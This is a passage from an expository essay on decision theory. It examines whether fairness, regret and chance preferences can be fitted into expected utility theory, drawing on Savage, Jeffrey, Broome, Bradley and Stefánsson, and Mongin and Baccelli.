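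In a 2024 forum post, *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options*, Anna Salamon asked whether every capable mind tends to become an expected utility maximiser. In a comment below it, a participant, apparently Salamon, grants that one could say Garrabrant's couple, Alice and Bob, "just care also about process-fairness", but finds it "more natural" to describe them as violating independence. Another participant, habryka, sees no conflict between the axioms and caring about how one's own mind works, and thinks the real test is roughly whether someone could exploit the agent with a series of bets.

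The commenter also wants to avoid "Grue-like" descriptions. The philosopher Nelson Goodman defined an object as *grue* if someone examines it before a certain date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but nobody expects emeralds first examined after that date to be blue. "£10, won in the toss" resembles grue because it ties a familiar thing to an arbitrary circumstance. "Atlanta, after Bob had a good chance" does not seem to, since people often talk about having had a fair chance. The commenter therefore gets little support from ordinary language here.

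Counting words or labels doesn't settle the matter either, because the count depends on the vocabulary. If a language had one short word for "received after a fair draw" and none for "received", material descriptions would be longer than those that mention the draw.

"Natural" might instead mean how the people involved would describe their own situation. We would then have to ask Alice and Bob, as Dreier recommends, and they might well mention fairness. Or a description might be natural if an observer can check it without knowing anyone's preferences. This test favours describing outcomes by city rather than by chances, since an observer can see where the couple moved but not how likely Bob was to get the job. But it would also exclude much that people plainly care about.

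Goodman's example suggests a third meaning, that a natural description is one that continues to work in new cases. By this standard, the commenter could turn out to be right about the couple. If we know the utilities that the geometric rule assigns to Alice and Bob, including the zero points, we can use the rule to predict how likely the job offer has to be before they change their fallback from Boston to Atlanta. With the utilities used earlier, they should switch at about 11%. A modeller who uses the label "after a good chance of California" has to find out separately what counts as a good chance. If the couple do switch at about 11%, the rule that violates independence has predicted something that a modeller using the label could only describe afterwards. If they switch at 50%, and do the same when Alice is the one hoping for a job, the label is the better description.

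## What finer descriptions of outcomes cost

Suppose the label does describe Alice and Bob better than the geometric rule. "Atlanta, after a good chance of California" is then an outcome, and the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem requires the couple to have preferences over every lottery over outcomes. One of these lotteries gives them that outcome for certain. Nobody could offer them this lottery, because if Atlanta is certain, they have no chance of California.

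### Options that nobody could offer

The mother with one treat has the same problem. Her four outcomes are that Abby or Ben gets the treat, either after a fair toss or because she picked that child. The theorem requires her to rank every mixture of these outcomes, including a lottery that gives "Abby, after a fair toss" a probability of 0.9 and "Ben, after a fair toss" a probability of 0.1. That lottery cannot exist, because a fair toss gives each child a probability of one half.

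In Savage's theory, the agent has to rank every possible assignment of outcomes to states. Broome calls this the *rectangular field assumption*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with someone deciding whether to take an umbrella on a walk. If "miserable wet stroll" is one of the outcomes, she must also rank an act that leads to a miserable wet stroll whether or not it rains.

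Broome proposed including regret and fairness in outcomes, and he saw that this conflicts with Savage's assumption that any outcome can occur in any state. Savage's axioms are plausible only if an outcome includes everything that affects its value, but the more it includes, the fewer states it can occur in. For example, "lemonade in hot weather" can't occur in a state where the weather is cold.

The economist Robert Aumann raised an objection of this kind in a 1971 letter to Savage. Savage replied that acts nobody can perform "serve something like construction lines in geometry", and that we can still ask whether they would be attractive. Bradley (2015), in *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, argues that Savage underestimated the problem. Life insurance pays out when the policyholder dies, and she values money differently depending on whether she is alive or dead, so the outcome has to be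 described as "paid and dead". Savage's theory then requires her to rank acts that leave her paid and dead in states where she is alive.

James Dreier argues that these impossible acts matter less than they seem to. He thinks people can discover preferences about things they could never choose, so the mother could imagine Abby winning a fair toss and compare that with picking Abby. This seems easy enough, but we would learn which she prefers but not by how much. To measure the strength of her preference, she would have to imagine a fair toss that Abby wins 90% of the time.

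### What is lost without them

If a modeller drops the impossible options, "Abby, after a fair toss" and "Ben, after a fair toss" are equally likely in every remaining option, so only the sum of their utilities affects the mother's ranking. The table gives two sets of utilities that fit her choices equally well.

| Outcome | One set of utilities | Another set |
|---|---|---|
| Abby, picked by her mother | 10 | 10 |
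| Ben, picked by his mother | 10 | 10 |
| Abby, after a fair toss | 12 | 20 |
| Ben, after a fair toss | 12 | 4 |
| Expected utility of the toss | 12 | 12 |

The mother doesn't mind which child wins the toss if she has the left-hand utilities and badly wants Abby to win if she has the right-hand ones, but her choices would be the same in both cases. The traveller in the first section had a definite utility for Bangkok because she could compare Bangkok for certain with a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam. The mother can't make the corresponding comparison, so her utilities are no longer unique up to a zero point and a unit.

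Savage's theorem also fails without the impossible acts, because the remaining acts are too few for his axioms to guarantee an expected utility function. A modeller may still find one that fits the agent's preferences, but can no longer infer that one exists just because those preferences satisfy the axioms.

### Jeffrey's theory

In 1965 the philosopher Richard Jeffrey published a decision theory that doesn't need impossible options. The agent ranks *propositions*, which are statements that can be true or false, such as "it will rain" or "Abby gets the treat". An act is just a proposition that the agent can make true. Suppose a proposition p can be true in n mutually exclusive ways, p₁, …, pₙ. Its value, which Jeffrey called its *desirability*, is

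Des(p) = Des(p₁)P(p₁ | p) + … + Des(pₙ)P(pₙ | p),

where P(p₁ | p) is the probability of p₁ given that p is true. For the mother,

Des(toss) = ½Des(toss, and Abby gets the treat) + ½Des(toss, and Ben gets the treat).

Jeffrey's ranking leaves out any proposition the agent is certain is false, but every proposition in this formula could be true. The mother can't arrange for Abby to win a fair toss, but she can come home and hear that Abby won one. If she would be just as pleased to hear that Ben had won, the utilities of 20 and 4 are wrong.

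The theory also works with incomplete descriptions. If the mother hears only that Abby got the treat, and thinks there is a 25% chance that someone tossed a coin for it, the news is worth 0.25 × 12 + 0.75 × 10 = 10.5. She would get the same answer if she divided the possibilities more finely, for example by the kind of coin. In Savage's theory, by contrast, a coarse description of a problem can lead to different advice from a complete one.

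Jeffrey's theory replaces independence with a weaker axiom called *averaging*. If two propositions cannot both be true, the proposition that one or the other is true can't be better than both or worse than both. So the toss can't be better than both of its possible results. The mother can still prefer tossing to picking either child, because "toss, and Abby gets the treat" can be better than "no toss, and Abby gets the treat".

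Averaging allows Allais's choices for the same reason. "I chose B and won nothing" and "I chose D and won nothing" are different propositions, and averaging doesn't require them to be equally desirable. An agent who finds the first much worse, as in the earlier example of regret, can choose A and D. Bradley and Stefánsson point out that the conflict returns if the modeller assumes, as modellers usually do when applying the theory, that winning nothing is equally bad after either choice. Jeffrey himself agreed with Savage that Allais's choices reveal an error of judgement.

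Jeffrey's theory has its own problem with uniqueness. In 1966 the mathematician Ethan Bolker proved that if an agent's preferences satisfy averaging and some other conditions, some pair of probability and desirability functions represents them. But many different pairs usually do. For example, a football fan might have either of these:

| Result | Probability | Desirability | Alternative probability | Alternative desirability |
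|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win | 1/3 | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Draw | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Loss | 1/3 | −1 | 1/6 | −2 |

Both pairs rank every combination of results in the same order. For instance, "win or draw" is worth 0.5 under one and 0.4 under the other, and both values fall between those of a win and a draw. So the fan's preferences don't reveal whether she thinks a win and a loss are equally likely or a win is three times as likely. The philosopher James Joyce thinks this is right, because reasonable conditions on preferences shouldn't be enough to determine a person's beliefs. Economists, who have traditionally wanted to infer beliefs from preferences, have largely ignored the theory.

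### Chances and unrealised possibilities

Bradley and Stefánsson think the modeller should explain what about the toss makes Abby's win fair, not just label the outcome "fair". They extend Jeffrey's theory by letting agents have desires about chances and about what would have happened if things had gone differently.

The work on chances argues against what Stefánsson and Bradley call *chance neutrality*, the principle that once you know whether something happened, it should not matter to you how likely it was. Bob violates this principle because he wanted a chance of getting his father's watch but didn't want the watch itself. So does a mountaineer who values a climb partly because she might be injured, although she doesn't want to be injured. Stefánsson and Bradley reject the objection that she really wants excitement or pride, arguing that she would value an equally exciting simulated climb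 much less.

Chance neutrality is a stronger assumption than it looks. Stefánsson and Bradley combine it with David Lewis's *Principal Principle*, which says roughly that if you know the chance of something, you should believe in it to that degree. Let L be a lottery that gives prizes A₁, …, Aₙ with chances c₁, …, cₙ. By Jeffrey's formula,

Des(L) = Des(L and A₁)P(A₁ | L) + … + Des(L and Aₙ)P(Aₙ | L).

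Chance neutrality allows us to replace Des(L and A₁) with Des(A₁), and the Principal Principle allows us to replace P(A₁ | L) with c₁. After doing the same for the other prizes, we have

Des(L) = c₁Des(A₁) + … + cₙDes(Aₙ),

which is von Neumann and Morgenstern's formula. Anyone who accepts the Principal Principle but rejects this formula as a requirement of rationality must therefore reject chance neutrality as a requirement too.

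Stefánsson and Bradley reject the formula because of Rabin's result about small bets. Suppose each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before, and someone turns down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $125 whenever she has less than $300,000. The formula implies that when she has $290,000, she must also turn down an even chance of losing $600 or gaining $36 billion. If she can dislike a risk for its own sake, she can refuse the small bet and take the large one. But Stefánsson and Bradley say they are not arguing against independence itself, since an agent can care about chances for their own sake and still satisfy it.

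Bradley and Stefánsson represent what would have happened by including in each possibility both what is actually true and what would be true if something else were the case. The table applies this to the hospital with one kidney, using illustrative desirabilities.

| Who gets the kidney | Who would have got it if the coin had landed the other way | Desirability |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | Bob | 12 |
| Bob | Ann | 12 |
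| Ann | Ann | 10 |
| Bob | Bob | 10 |

If the hospital tosses a coin, one of the top two rows will be true, so the toss is worth 12. If it gives the kidney to Ann without a toss, the third row will be true, which is worth 10. Whether the hospital tosses the coin determines which rows are possible, so the modeller doesn't need a separate label for fairness.

For Allais's chooser, the second column would record whether she would have been guaranteed a prize had she chosen differently. If winning nothing is worse for her when she gave up a guaranteed prize, she can again choose A and D. Bradley and Stefánsson see an advantage in explaining both cases with the same idea, whereas Broome adds regret to one and fairness to the other.

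### Getting back to expected utility

Bradley and Stefánsson show that an agent who satisfies Jeffrey's theory maximises expected utility only if she also meets two conditions. *Ethical actualism* is the claim that only what actually happens matters. *Separability* is the claim that the desirability of what would happen if the coin landed heads doesn't depend on what would happen if it landed tails.

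A hospital director who favours Ann could satisfy separability without satisfying actualism. Even after the coin has landed heads and Ann has the kidney, the director might be glad that Ann would also have got it on tails. Bradley and Stefánsson think that Samuelson conflated the two conditions. His point that only one side of a coin can come up supports actualism. Actualism does not imply independence without further assumptions, though Allais's and Diamond's examples seem to meet those assumptions.

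Separability also restricts beliefs. Bradley and Stefánsson prove that if it holds in general, learning what would happen in one case can never tell you anything about what would happen in another. Suppose a prize is equally likely to be in either of two boxes, and you are about to open the left one. If you learn that you would win by opening the right one, you know that the left one is empty. Yet separability implies a 1/4 chance that you would win whichever box you opened, which is impossible with only one prize. Bradley and Stefánsson conclude that rationality doesn't require people to maximise expected utility.

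A defender of Savage could reply that the state should include the location of the prize. Then each act has a settled result in each state, and the problem disappears. But the agent must describe her problem in the right way before the theory applies, and Bradley and Stefánsson prefer Jeffrey's theory because real agents can rarely do this.

### Mongin and Baccelli's reply

In *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes*, Mongin and Baccelli (2020) discuss the published version of Bradley's book, which develops the same approach. They agree that expected utility is not a universal requirement of rationality, but don't think Jeffrey's theory is a good way to show it.

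They argue that the theory is less general than it looks. Bolker's theorem requires every proposition to be endlessly divisible into finer ones, and together with his other technical conditions this allows the propositions essentially only one mathematical structure. Savage's theorem is also restrictive, but later theorists proved versions for other settings, including one with finitely many states. The theory they criticize also leaves out propositions with a probability of zero, which matter in game theory. For example, a player may need to plan for a move that she is certain her opponent won't make.

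Mongin and Baccelli's most damaging objection is that the probabilities and desirabilities in Bradley's expected utility formulas aren't unique. Different pairs can represent the same preferences but give different answers, and the preferences don't determine which answer is right. Suppose someone has fixed the football match so that the fan's team wins if a coin lands heads and loses if it lands tails. If she doesn't care about the coin itself, heads has a probability of 1/2 under both pairs in the fan's table. With the original desirabilities, the expected utility of the fixed match is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0, the same as a draw. With the alternative ones, it is 0.5 × 2/3 + 0.5 × (−2), or about −0.67, which is worse than a draw.

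Joyce solves this problem by adding a separate ranking of which propositions the agent thinks more likely. Bradley says in the book that he will use Joyce's version of the theorem. Mongin and Baccelli point out that this has a philosophical drawback, because decision theorists have usually tried to derive an agent's beliefs from her preferences alone.

Mongin and Baccelli also raise a new objection to redescribing Allais's choices. As two-stage lotteries, B and D both give an 11% chance of playing the same second lottery, and they differ only in the other 89%. Once the agent reaches the second lottery, the 89% branch is in the past, so Mongin and Baccelli see no reason why losing should be more painful after choosing B than after choosing D. If losing is no more painful after B, a modeller can keep the "regret" label only by denying that the two-stage and single-draw versions of B are equivalent.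 But that equivalence is part of expected utility theory, which the label was meant to defend.

This objection is strong against regret when the same draws settle both options, because the loser has then missed the same 100 million in both choices. It is much weaker against the mother or the hospital, because they care about a chance that someone had and lost, and so would say that the past still matters.

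Mongin and Baccelli prefer to leave regret out of the outcomes and let it affect how the agent evaluates them. They think building a theory of regret on outcomes such as "£10 with regret" would be "utterly unpractical". Schwarz prefers to restrict the utility function, but grants that they may be right for some applications.

### What each description forbids

Someone who chooses between A and B and then between C and D can make four pairs of choices. The table shows which pairs are compatible with expected utility under different descriptions of the outcomes, assuming strict preferences.

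| Choices | Money only | Winning nothing after B can have any utility | Winning nothing after B can only be worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| A and D | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| B and C | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden |
| B and D | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

Expected utility theory rules out two of the four pairs of choices when outcomes are described only by money, but none when the modeller describes outcomes fully and puts no limit on their utilities. For example, someone who is proud of having taken a risk might assign a utility of 6 to winning nothing after choosing B, and 0 to winning nothing after any other choice. If she assigns 10 to winning 100 million and 10.5 to winning 500 million, she chooses B over A, with expected utilities of 10.01 and 10, and C over D, with expected utilities of 1.1 and 1.05.

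The modeller can recover one prediction by assuming that regret can only make an outcome worse. Someone who prefers B to A despite the regret would prefer B even more strongly without it, so she must prefer D to C. But most participants in the experiment by Baillon and colleagues chose B and C. A modeller could explain this too, by adding regret at having missed the top prize after choosing A, but then all four pairs of choices are consistent with the model again.

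Bradley thinks that redescribing the outcomes helps to defend the sure-thing principle as a standard of rationality, but makes the principle unattractive as part of a testable theory of what people do. An experimenter can see which option someone takes but not what she thinks it will lead to. The experimenter could describe the options to her in words or ask her how she sees them, but Bradley asks why an experimenter who has to rely on words anyway shouldn't simply ask people what they prefer.
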